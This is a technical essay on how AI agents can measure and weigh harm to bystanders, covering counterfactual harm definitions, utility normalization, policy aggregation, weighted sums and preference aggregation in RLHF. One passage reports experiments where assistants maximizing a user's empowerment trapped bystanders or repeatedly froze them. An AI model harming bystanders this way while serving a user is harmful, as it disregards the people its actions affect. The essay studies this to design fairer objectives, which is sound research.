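where U is the person's utility and y* is an outcome that the default action might have had for the same person in the same circumstances. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues give it the objective U − λh instead, where a positive λ makes harm count for more than benefit.

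Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent recovery rate, but Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10 percent of all patients.

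An objective that depends only on outcomes cannot make this distinction. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalizes variance never does so at any penalty size, and with a large enough penalty it cancels her investment, treating ordinary market risk as if the assistant had caused it. An assistant that penalizes harm adds the $10 once the penalty weight λ is large enough.

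Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, the level a person can reasonably expect. An action harms her if two conditions hold:

- Her utility is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit her. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip has suffered a harm, because he can expect one, but in a country without that custom he has not. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same authors measure the amount as

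max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the actual utility and u′ is the utility of the better outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the largest figure counts. When Alice can tip at most $5 because that is all the cash she has, tipping $5 does no harm, even if the customary tip is $20.

Applied to the two treatments, with recovery as the default, this definition gives different figures:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
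|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share harmed, Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Share harmed, Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Under Treatment 2, 20 percent of patients die, all of them from the treatment. The same share die under Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, or 16 percent of all patients.

Beckers and colleagues object that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so minimizing harm would favour no treatment over Treatment 2. This objection holds if the doctor only minimizes harm, but under the objective U − λh, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 scores higher when λ is below 3. Richens and colleagues reply that a drug which leaves no patient worse off than before is merely less beneficial than its rival. For a side-effect penalty, Richens and colleagues'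 comparison seems more natural, since the designer wants to know how much worse off the agent's presence made people.

The causal definition is also awkward as a guide to action. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The passenger, Bob, has a utility of 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if he is unhurt, which is the default. Their test of causation allows some facts to be held fixed, in this case that the car never hit the stationary one. With that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve did 0.5 of harm. Driving on would also do 0.5 of harm, because the best alternative to it is hitting the fence. A car that minimized this quantity would therefore rank the two crashes equally. They also define a stricter notion of harm that excludes cases where the alternative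 would have been worse, which assigns 0 to the swerve and 0.5 to driving on.

A penalty can instead depend on how many people an action harms. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the harm rate, the share of people who do worse than under a reference action. In its example with four patients and two treatment stages, surgery at both stages gives a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of one half, while surgery followed by medication gives 29 and one quarter. Among the robot's plans, however, P1 has the lowest harm rate because only Cleo loses anything, and the rate doesn't measure how much she loses. The paper also defines a harm value, which measures the size of the losses and would be the safer choice here.

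Whichever measure the designer uses, the reference has to stay the same across comparisons. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example in which tuberculosis patients can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. All three options average 3.5 on a scale from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure. This can happen because each comparison uses a new reference and counts only who does worse, not by how much. A robot whose baseline resets to its latest routine after every update could likewise make a series of changes that each look harmless and end up with a routine that most residents would reject in favour of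 the original.

### Complaints against a loss and claims to a level

The moral case for measuring losses comes largely from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, people may object only to what a principle does to them personally, a restriction meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good. Scanlon adds that it is unreasonable to object to a burden if every alternative would impose a much greater one on somebody else. If a burden is a loss, this reasoning supports P2, because Ana can complain about losing 5 points but every other plan takes at least 10 from someone.

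Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objects that considering only individual complaints fails to account for distributive justice when people start from unequal levels. Losing five points may matter far more to Cleo, who has 20, than to Ana, who has 50, but a list of losses records 5 for both. The baseline may also be unfair. If Ben has 50 partly because he parks his motorbike across the ramp that Cleo needs, a robot that measures losses will protect his advantage. Measuring levels of welfare avoids this problem because levels do not depend on who had what before.

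The objection to using levels of welfare is that some bystanders lose out because of disadvantages the agent did not cause. Under P3, Ana loses 20 points because Cleo was badly off before the robot arrived, and it is hard to see why a delivery robot should have the authority to make that choice. The objection is weaker when the agent's job is to distribute something, as with a program that assigns lift times, because its work must produce some distribution and nobody has a prior claim to a particular slot.

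A complaint can also depend on both loss and level. In the Complaint Model that Voorhoeve examines in *Should Losses Count?*, its size depends on the person's level of welfare and on how far she falls short of the best level she could have had under any available option. Dividing the loss by the final level is one simple way to combine the two. Under P2, Cleo's complaint is then 4/16, or 0.25, and Ana's is 5/45, or about 0.11, although Ana loses more points. P2 ties with P4, where Ben's complaint is 10/40, also 0.25.

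When losses are measured from the best available option, a plan the robot would never follow can change its choice. Suppose the robot discovers a fifth plan that leads to (60, 50, 0). Cleo would lose everything, so the robot has no reason to choose it. But Ana could now have had 60, which adds 10 to her loss under each of the original plans. P2's largest loss rises from 5 to 15, so the robot, judging by losses alone, now prefers P1 or P4, whose largest losses are 10. A cap like the default utility of Beckers and colleagues prevents this. If 50 is the most that Ana can reasonably expect, the fifth plan doesn't increase her loss, and the robot stays with P2.

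## Putting different bystanders' values on a common scale

The calculations so far assume that one point means the same for Ana, Ben and Cleo. If a robot learns a separate value function for each resident, nothing ensures that the functions use the same scale. The robot might learn Cleo's preferences perfectly but record them in smaller units, making all her values ten times as large.

| Plan | Levels (Ana, Ben, Cleo × 10) | Total | Lowest level |
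|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50, 50, 100 | 200 | **50** |
| P2 | 45, 45, 160 | 250 | 45 |
| P3 | 30, 45, 200 | **275** | 30 |
| P4 | 50, 40, 170 | 260 | 40 |

The change of units gives Cleo more influence under the sum rule, which switches from P1 to P3 because the gap between those plans is now 100 points for her and only 25 for Ana and Ben together. She gets less protection under maximin on levels, which switches from P3 to P1 because she no longer looks badly off. The Nash product still picks P4, since the change multiplies every plan's product by ten.

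### What choices reveal about values

Suppose Cleo is indifferent between P4 for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of P3 and a 30 percent chance of P1. Then P4 lies 70 percent of the way from P1 to P3 on her scale. Her choices fix these proportions but not the numbers at the two ends, so P1 and P3 could be 10 and 20, 100 and 200, or 0 and 1. If u describes someone's choices between gambles, so does any positive affine transformation a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

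In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the matching result for reinforcement learning. Even with unlimited data, a person's choices between gambles over whole courses of events determine their total reward only up to a positive affine transformation.

Watching what someone does reveals less. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

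R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best behaviour stays the same, but the value of every state s falls by Φ(s). A robot that watches Cleo only after finishing its task may therefore learn how she copes with a blocked lift, but not how much worse off she is than if the lift were free. To learn that, it needs her to compare the two situations, or it has to assume something about her rewards.

The considerate-agent experiments mostly assume that everyone loses one point per step. Steps then serve as a common unit, as dollars or minutes could, but the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose Ana would pay $3 to save a minute and Cleo would pay 50 cents, and the robot can either save Ana a minute or save Cleo $2. Helping Ana is better when measured in dollars, by 3 to 2, but helping Cleo is better when measured in minutes, by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into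 Preference Aggregation* that consumer surplus, the standard economic measure of consumers' total benefit, has this flaw.

Mistakes in people's choices seem to offer a way out. A common model assumes that a person picks the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β·Δ))

where Δ is the difference in value and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is known, the frequency of her mistakes reveals the size of Δ. The data, however, determine only the product β·Δ. Someone who picks the better option 73 percent of the time might have a difference of 1 and a β of 1, or a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1. A designer who assumes the same β for everyone gives larger values, and so more weight in a sum, to residents who answer carefully.

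Recent work on learning from human feedback addresses parts of this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the scale vary with each teacher's characteristics, estimates it together with the reward, and interprets it as the teacher's rationality. If a large scale instead means that the person cares a lot, this interpretation discards information that a sum across people needs. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to learn the average of users' utilities, which has a clear meaning only if those utilities share a unit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, leaves open whether the target should be an average, a separate utility for each subgroup or person, or a robust aggregate.

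### What each rule has to compare

Between 1970 and 1980, the economists Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts worked out which comparisons between people the main aggregation rules require. Their test is to change the numbers and see whether a rule's ranking survives. If it does, the rule makes no use of whatever the change destroyed. Applied to the rules here, the test gives these results:

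| Rule | What it must compare between people | Changes that leave its ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | Units | A separate constant for each person, and one multiplier for all |
| Maximin and leximin on levels | Levels | Any increasing function, if it is the same for everyone |
| Smallest largest loss | Sizes of losses | A separate constant for each person, if it also shifts the baseline |
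| Generalized Gini rule on levels | Units and levels | One multiplier and one constant for all |
| Nash product | Neither, once each person has a disagreement point | A separate multiplier for each person, and a constant if it also shifts the disagreement point |
| Rules that use only each person's ranking | Neither | A separate increasing function for each person |

Adding 40 to all of Cleo's original levels changes her levels but not her units. Every plan's total rises by 40, so the sum rule still picks P1, but maximin switches from P3 to P1. Taking the square root of everyone's original levels instead keeps the levels in the same order, so maximin still picks P3, but the sum rule switches from P1 to P4.

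A designer who uses losses therefore needs to know less than one who uses levels. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant in a person's values, so only the unit has to be matched. The unit can still change which plan is selected. Multiplying Cleo's values by ten makes the largest losses under the four plans 100, 40, 20 and 30, so the rule that minimizes the largest loss selects P3 instead of P2.

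The choice of units similarly affects measures of a system's efficiency. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example in which two players choose strategies independently, and the best attainable total payoff is 1.5 times the total they reach. Tripling one player's payoffs changes neither player's behaviour but raises the ratio to 1.625.

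Peitler and Schlag prove a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for people whose preferences cover gambles. If a rule ranks options consistently, respects unanimous preferences and treats people alike, its ranking must depend on people's preferences over unavailable options, on which other options are available, or on both. A method that avoids comparisons between people and builds a common scale from their preferences alone therefore has to let other options affect the result.

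### Range and variance normalization

The simplest such method gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

(uᵢ − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ)

Economists call summing these scores relative utilitarianism. If someone is indifferent between all the options, the formula would divide by zero, so that person scores 0 for every option. Cleo's scores for the robot's four plans are 0, 0.6, 1 and 0.7, and multiplying her values by ten does not change them. The three residents' scores add up to 2.0 for P1, 1.85 for P2, 1.5 for P3 and 1.7 for P4, so the robot follows P1.

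Variance normalization uses the spread of all the options instead of the two extremes:

(uᵢ − mean of uᵢ) / (standard deviation of uᵢ)

Two changes to the example show how these methods can fail. The first adds a fourth resident, Dina, whose level is 50 under every plan except P1, where trolley noise lowers it to 49. The second gives the robot an extra plan that leads to (0, 40, 10), which is no better for any of the original three residents than any existing plan.

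| Method | Original plans | Cleo's values × 10 | With Dina | With the extra plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw levels | P1 | P3 | P1 | P1 |
| Sum after range normalization | P1 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| Sum after variance normalization | P1 | P1 | P2 | P3 |

Range normalization gives Dina's one-point loss the same weight as the 10-point gap between Cleo's worst and best plans. It would do the same if the trolley lowered Dina's value by only a hundredth of a point, even if that hundredth were an error in her learned value function. A designer could set a minimum for the denominator, but to use the same five-point minimum for everyone, the designer must assume that their values already share a common unit.

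The extra plan changes the choice even though the robot would never follow it. It stretches Ana's range from 20 points to 50, so the 20 points she loses under P3 count for 0.4 instead of 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection against range normalization to Arrow in 1951. The objection is serious for a robot, which could follow a huge number of policies, some of them terrible. If one of them would trap Ana in her flat, that policy sets the bottom of her scale, and her ordinary losses count for very little. The people whom the robot could hurt most would then get the least weight for each point they lose.

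When only two plans are available, range and variance normalization both turn into a majority vote, because each person's better plan gets the top score however small the difference. The robot would choose P3 over P4 by two residents to one, and P4 over P2 by two to one, but would rank P2 and P3 equally. Peitler and Schlag discuss an extreme case in which four children would each have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child were left to die. Normalized over these two outcomes alone, the scores favour letting the child die by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's range, and saving the fifth child scores higher.

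*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which deals mainly with weighing rival moral theories, recommends setting the scale once, across all the choices a decision-maker might face, weighted by their prior probability. A choice can then matter a lot to one person and little to another. Dina's trolley would count for little if other decisions affect her more, but not if the robot rarely affects her. The method requires a list of possible choices and their probabilities, and Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can choose which outcomes are relevant can justify nearly any decision.

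The same article argues for variance over range because range normalization gives too much influence to anyone who sees options as all or nothing. It gives the example of Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in an absolute ban on lying. Range normalization makes one lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony under utilitarianism, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Variance normalization reduces this imbalance, but it is meant to give every theory or person an "equal say", which suits a vote better than a side-effect penalty. Dina has little at stake in the robot's route, so it is hard to see why she should have as much say over it as Cleo.

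Normalization stops people from gaining influence by reporting very large numbers, which is a reason *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives for using it. People can still misreport how much they value the options between their best and worst. If Cleo pretends that P2 is as good for her as P3, P2's total rises from 1.85 to 2.25 and the robot switches from P1 to P2, which leaves her with 16 points instead of 10. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator is vulnerable to lying.

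Some training algorithms normalize rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) subtracts the mean from each learning agent's returns and divides by their standard deviation in each round of training. It proves that a positive affine change to the rewards then has no effect on learning. *MO-GRPO* (2025) achieves the same invariance when one model learns from several reward functions. Neither method combines the values of different bystanders. A designer who adapted one for that purpose would have to watch for changes in scale during training, because once the robot rarely harms Ana, her returns hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies whatever variation remains.

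The way each person's weights are normalized can affect the combined result. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask each participant about 40 questions to learn how they weigh goals such as survival after a transplant and deaths on the waiting list. The method can scale a participant's weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Both scalings describe the same preferences for one person, but they can give different results when summed across people. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of two goals, and another cares about both equally. If each participant's weights add up to 1, the combined weights are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the squares add up to 1, the combined weights are about 1.71 and 0.71, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1.

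### Setting the coefficients by hand

A designer can also match the units directly by giving each bystander a caring coefficient. If Cleo's values are ten times too large, a coefficient of 0.1 corrects them. Alamdari and colleagues mention this remedy for cases where agents' rewards have very different scales, but add that suitable coefficients may be hard to determine.

A bystander's coefficient is ambiguous because it can express either a deliberate priority or a conversion of units. In the garden experiment, the acting agent builds a fence when the owner's loss of 20 points has a coefficient of 10, and it would do the same if the loss were 200 points and the coefficient 1. The designer might choose 10 because they think the owner matters ten times as much as others, or because they think her learned values are ten times too small. It would be clearer to write the coefficient as a product,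 wᵢ·cᵢ, where wᵢ expresses any deliberate priority and cᵢ converts the units. Anyone who objects to the agent's behaviour could then tell which factor to dispute.

Multiplying each person's values by a coefficient corrects only the unit of measurement. This is enough for the sum rule and for rules that use losses, but maximin applied to levels also requires adding a constant to each person's values.

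When one person has several goals, their choices can reveal the right weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the reward learned for each of several values differs from the original only by a constant factor, which the weights in a linear combination can absorb. A person's choices between safety and speed can show how much of one they would give up for the other, but none of Cleo's choices shows how many of her points are worth one of Ana's.

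The designer therefore has to judge when two people's losses are equally bad. One approach is to pick an event and give it the same value for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes an economic version by Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), who scale people's utilities so that a little extra consumption at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone. The robot's designer might count a missed medical appointment as a loss of 20 points for each resident. A five-minute wait for the lift would be a worse choice, because Cleo's bad knee makes standing harder for her. Residents may dispute the chosen event, but they can understand what they are disputing, and the event doesn't change when the robot acquires a new plan.

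### Ranking policies instead of measuring them

The remaining approach uses only the order in which each person ranks the policies. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) develop it in *Policy Aggregation* for people with different reward functions in the same Markov decision process. They argue that rules unaffected by positive affine transformations of a reward function are strongly preferable, because behaviour can't be used to tell the transformed function from the original.

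There are infinitely many policies, since a policy may choose at random, so counting them is impossible. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all the policies fill a many-sided solid, or polytope. Volume then takes the place of counting:

Fᵢ(π) = the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that person i likes no better than π

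If Fᵢ(π) is 0.8, person i likes π at least as much as 80 percent of all policies. The paper turns several voting rules into rules for choosing a policy:

- Max-quantile picks the policy with the highest value of the smallest Fᵢ(π), so it is maximin applied to ranks.
- The Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of Fᵢ(π), so it is the sum rule applied to ranks.
- Approval voting picks the policy that most people place above a threshold, such as 90 percent of all policies.

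There is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as about 37 percent (exactly 1/e) of the others. The proof uses the centre of mass of the polytope whose points represent policies. Any flat cut through that centre leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so each person likes the corresponding policy at least as much as that share of the others. No higher share can be guaranteed in general, as shown by a case with one state and equal numbers of people and actions, where each person wants a different action.

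When only the four plans in the robot's example are ranked, the Borda count picks P1 and max-quantile picks P2. Multiplying Cleo's values by ten changes neither choice. But the ranks don't reflect how much she loses. If P1 left her at −1,000, it would still be her last choice, and the Borda count would still pick it.

Ranking random mixtures of the plans, as well as the plans themselves, recovers some of this information. Cleo likes P2 at least as much as about 51 percent of all mixtures of the four plans. If P1 left her at −1,000, almost every mixture would contain enough of P1 to be worse for her than P2, so the figure would be above 99 percent.

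One weakness of the volume is that it depends on how the designer describes the robot's actions. With one state and two actions, half of all policies choose the first action more than half the time. If the designer lists that action twice under different names, the share rises to three quarters, even though the robot can't do anything new.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia tested these rules in a simulation with five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 possible states. At each step, an inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. An unvisited warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Several agents each care about certain warehouses and receive a penalty when one of those warehouses has an incident and the inspector isn't there.

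The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of agents. With five agents, one agent's penalties could be up to 20 times as large as another's for the same kind of incident. The utilitarian rule maximized the sum of the agents' raw returns, and the egalitarian rule applied leximin to them. The researchers sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate each agent's ranking and averaged the results over ten versions of the environment.

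In one scenario, five agents each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten agents cared about random subsets of the warehouses. The outcomes were scored with the Gini index, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same, and with Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the agents' returns.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
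|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five agents, the utilitarian rule almost ignored one of them. The egalitarian rule did better but still produced far more inequality than max-quantile, probably because all the returns are negative, so an agent with a large multiplier looks worst off and attracts the inspector. Cleo's multiplied values had the opposite effect under maximin because they were positive. With ten agents, max-quantile still gave the most equal outcome, but the Borda count gave higher Nash welfare.

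The scoring is biased toward rules that ignore scale, because both measures normalize each agent's returns from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best, while the utilitarian and egalitarian rules used raw returns. This is reasonable if the multipliers are meaningless, as when they come from an arbitrary choice of units. But if one agent's penalties are 20 times as large because its warehouse stores medicine, there is good reason to send the inspector there, and the utilitarian rule scores lower for doing so.

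The experiment therefore gives good evidence that unmatched units can ruin the sum rule and leximin, but weaker evidence that ranking is the remedy. The table has no row for the sum rule or leximin applied to range-normalized returns. Such a row would show how much of the improvement comes from using ranks and how much from removing the multipliers.

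## Adding the losses up

If the residents' losses share a unit, the simplest way to combine them is to add them. Every loss changes the sum, no matter how small the loss is or who bears it. Adding is also convenient for training, because the total is the same whether the designer first adds up each person's losses over time or everyone's losses at each step. A standard learning algorithm can therefore treat the sum like any other reward.

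### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument from equal chances asks a chooser to imagine being anyone in the building. A theorem he proved in 1955 supports the sum without that step, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, rely on it to justify weighted sums for AI systems that affect many people. Applied to the robot, it has three assumptions:

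- Each resident ranks gambles by their expected value to that resident.
- The robot ranks gambles by the expected value of some score of its own.
- If every resident is indifferent between two gambles, the robot is too.

The robot's score must then be a weighted sum of the residents' values, plus a constant.

An example with two residents shows why maximin fails these conditions. A coin toss leads to levels of either (20, 10) or (10, 20), so each resident expects 15 and is indifferent between the toss and a certain (15, 15). Maximin scores both results of the toss at 10 and the certain outcome at 15, so the robot prefers the certain outcome even though both residents are indifferent. If the designer applies maximin to expected levels instead, the toss scores 15, which is higher than the score of either result, so the robot no longer ranks gambles by expected score.

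The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be, and its assumption about the robot is disputable. A robot that rates (20, 10) and (10, 20) equally must rate a coin toss between them the same as either one. Anyone who thinks tossing a coin is fairer than giving one resident the 20 has to reject that assumption.

### How the sum concentrates harm

Suppose a robot can take 99 points from one person or 1 point from each of a hundred people. Under the sum rule, it takes 99 points from the one person, because the losses in the other option total 100. In the apartment building, the rule selects P1, which puts the whole loss on Cleo, who starts lowest. It would still select P1 if her loss rose from 10 points to 12, because the losses under the next best plan, P4, total 13.

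A defender of the sum can reply that if the points measure welfare, a loss of 99 is 99 times as bad as a loss of 1. People who find the choice shocking may be thinking of the points as dollars or minutes. Losing $99 can hurt a poor person more than 99 times as much as losing $1, and a good measure of welfare would count that extra harm. The reply is sound, but it depends on a better measure than most agents have. In the considerate-agent experiments, each step is a loss of one point, so the hundredth extra step of a detour counts no more than the first.

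Adding up losses can cause two problems. First, a large group can outweigh a small one. If a quiet route takes 1 point from each of 90 residents and a noisy route takes 8 points from each of 10 others, the robot chooses the noisy route because the total loss is 80 rather than 90. With 50 residents on each side, it would choose the quiet route. Second, one person can suffer a severe loss even when hardly anyone is on the other side. The robot would take 30 points from Ana rather than 16 each from Ana and Ben, because the second option totals 32.

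### What weights can and cannot repair

Weights protect the outvoted group fairly well if the designer knows which group it is. Any weight above 1.125 on the ten residents near the noisy route makes the robot choose the quiet route.

Weights can also help Cleo. If the others have a weight of 1, the robot follows P1 until her weight reaches about 1.43, then P4 until it reaches 5, and P3 after that. But Cleo's weight doesn't help Ana when the choice is between Ana losing 30 points alone and losing 16 alongside Ben. A higher weight for Ana would protect her in that case but leave Ben exposed if the roles were reversed. Raising everyone's weight by the same factor doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both totals by that factor. Fixed weights are assigned to particular people, so they can't respond to the size of a loss that might fall on anyone.

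A designer can respond to severe losses by maximizing the sum subject to a floor under each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy with such floors also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, in which person n's weight is

wₙ + ηₙ, with ηₙ ≥ 0

The extra weight ηₙ is positive only for people whose floor limits the choice. Suitable weights therefore exist, but the designer can find them only by solving the problem with the floors.

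Suppose Cleo must have at least 15 points on average, and the robot may alternate between plans. The smallest total loss comes from following P4 on five days out of seven and P1 on the other two. Cleo's extra weight is then 3/7, or about 0.43, which makes P1 and P4 tie. She still drops to 10 on the two P1 days. If she must have at least 15 every day, the robot must follow P4 every day.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested floors using data from 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. They estimated each person's preferences from those comparisons and computed which model would give the highest total welfare. Some people did worse under that model than they would have if it had picked between answers at random. Floors removed the worst of these losses, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose floors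 limited the choice. These results draw on real disagreements, but they depend on the assumption that 15 features of an answer capture what people care about.

### Equal totals with different victims

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up expected harm can mislead. They compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 by one unit each. Under one policy the victims are effectively random, and under the other they all come from one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. The sum is 1,000 in both cases. The sum is also the same whether a policy is certain to harm one particular person or gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, although people find it especially troubling to single out a victim.

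Adding up harm does avoid one notorious result of adding up welfare. If a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs, killing him would produce more total welfare. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default. Relative to that default, killing him harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so leaving him alone causes the least total harm.

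To deal with uncertain harm, they draw on Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*. Psychologists have found that people often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Heidari and colleagues therefore replace each probability pᵢ with a perceived probability w(pᵢ) and add up the results:

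perceived harm = w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

One common form of the curve is w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, one unit of harm among 100 people gives these totals:

| Who bears the risk | Expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for certain | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two people, 1/2 each | 1 | 0.87 |
| Three people, 1/3 each | 1 | 1.05 |
| All 100 people, 1/100 each | 1 | 11.70 |

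Heidari and colleagues prove that for this curve the two-person split always gives the lowest perceived harm. The weighting avoids making any one person certain to be harmed, but it concentrates the risk on two people and makes an equal lottery look far worse than either alternative. They suggest this may help explain why the United States changed its military draft, which had left men uncertain from age 18 to 26, so that the risk fell mostly on one age group at a time.

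Beckers and colleagues insist their analysis is interpretive and does not recommend any way of allocating risk. They also exclude cases where concentrating harm reduces the total, so their analysis does not cover the choice between P1 and P4. They add that people sometimes ignore small probabilities instead of exaggerating them, and use this to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. In the puzzle, a one-in-a-million risk of death for five million people seems less bad than five million headaches, but worse than one certain death. The risk seems negligible when it comes from driving to buy headache tablets and alarming when it comes from poison gas. A designer who built such reactions into a penalty would have to decide which one applied to the risks a robot creates, and might then protect people less from familiar dangers than from equally likely unfamiliar ones.

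For groups, Beckers and colleagues propose a direct correction. The designer lists the groups that a policy must not single out, and a group may consist of one person. The penalty is the summed harm plus a fixed amount α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. (This α is unrelated to the one in the curve.)

If each resident counts as a group and α is 100, the robot's choice changes oddly with β. With β = 6, P1 and P3 incur the extra penalty, and the robot picks P4. With β = 5, P4 incurs it too, and the robot picks P2. With β = 0.3, every plan incurs it, so the extra amounts cancel and the robot returns to P1. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the rule falls back on the plain sum when every policy harms some listed group. A penalty that grew with the size of the excess would avoid this sudden reversal.

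### Adding a bystander's empowerment to the user's

An assistant that serves only its user gives the bystander a weight of zero. That was the case in the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, who generated 100 layouts on a five-by-five grid for each set of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment under each combination of abilities and objective:

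| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by staying on its goal. Others never moved a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when it came near the user.

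Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test of a remedy, training an assistant to maximize the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which agents had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell, both significantly.

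The sum helped a good deal but did not reliably protect the bystander, possibly because it permits any loss to the bystander that gives the user a larger gain. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for choosing the weights, and that with more bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each one can take. The test had only one bystander, so it cannot show how the sum would divide losses among several.

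### Minority preferences in pooled feedback

Most research on the outvoted group concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers at a time, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These people are raters rather than bystanders, but their preferences also have to be combined into one number.

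Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their share of the data. They simulated two groups of raters with conflicting tastes and varied their proportions. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 66.8 percent of one group's choices and 70.4 percent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 71.6 percent of the first group's choices and 42 percent of the second's, which is worse than chance.

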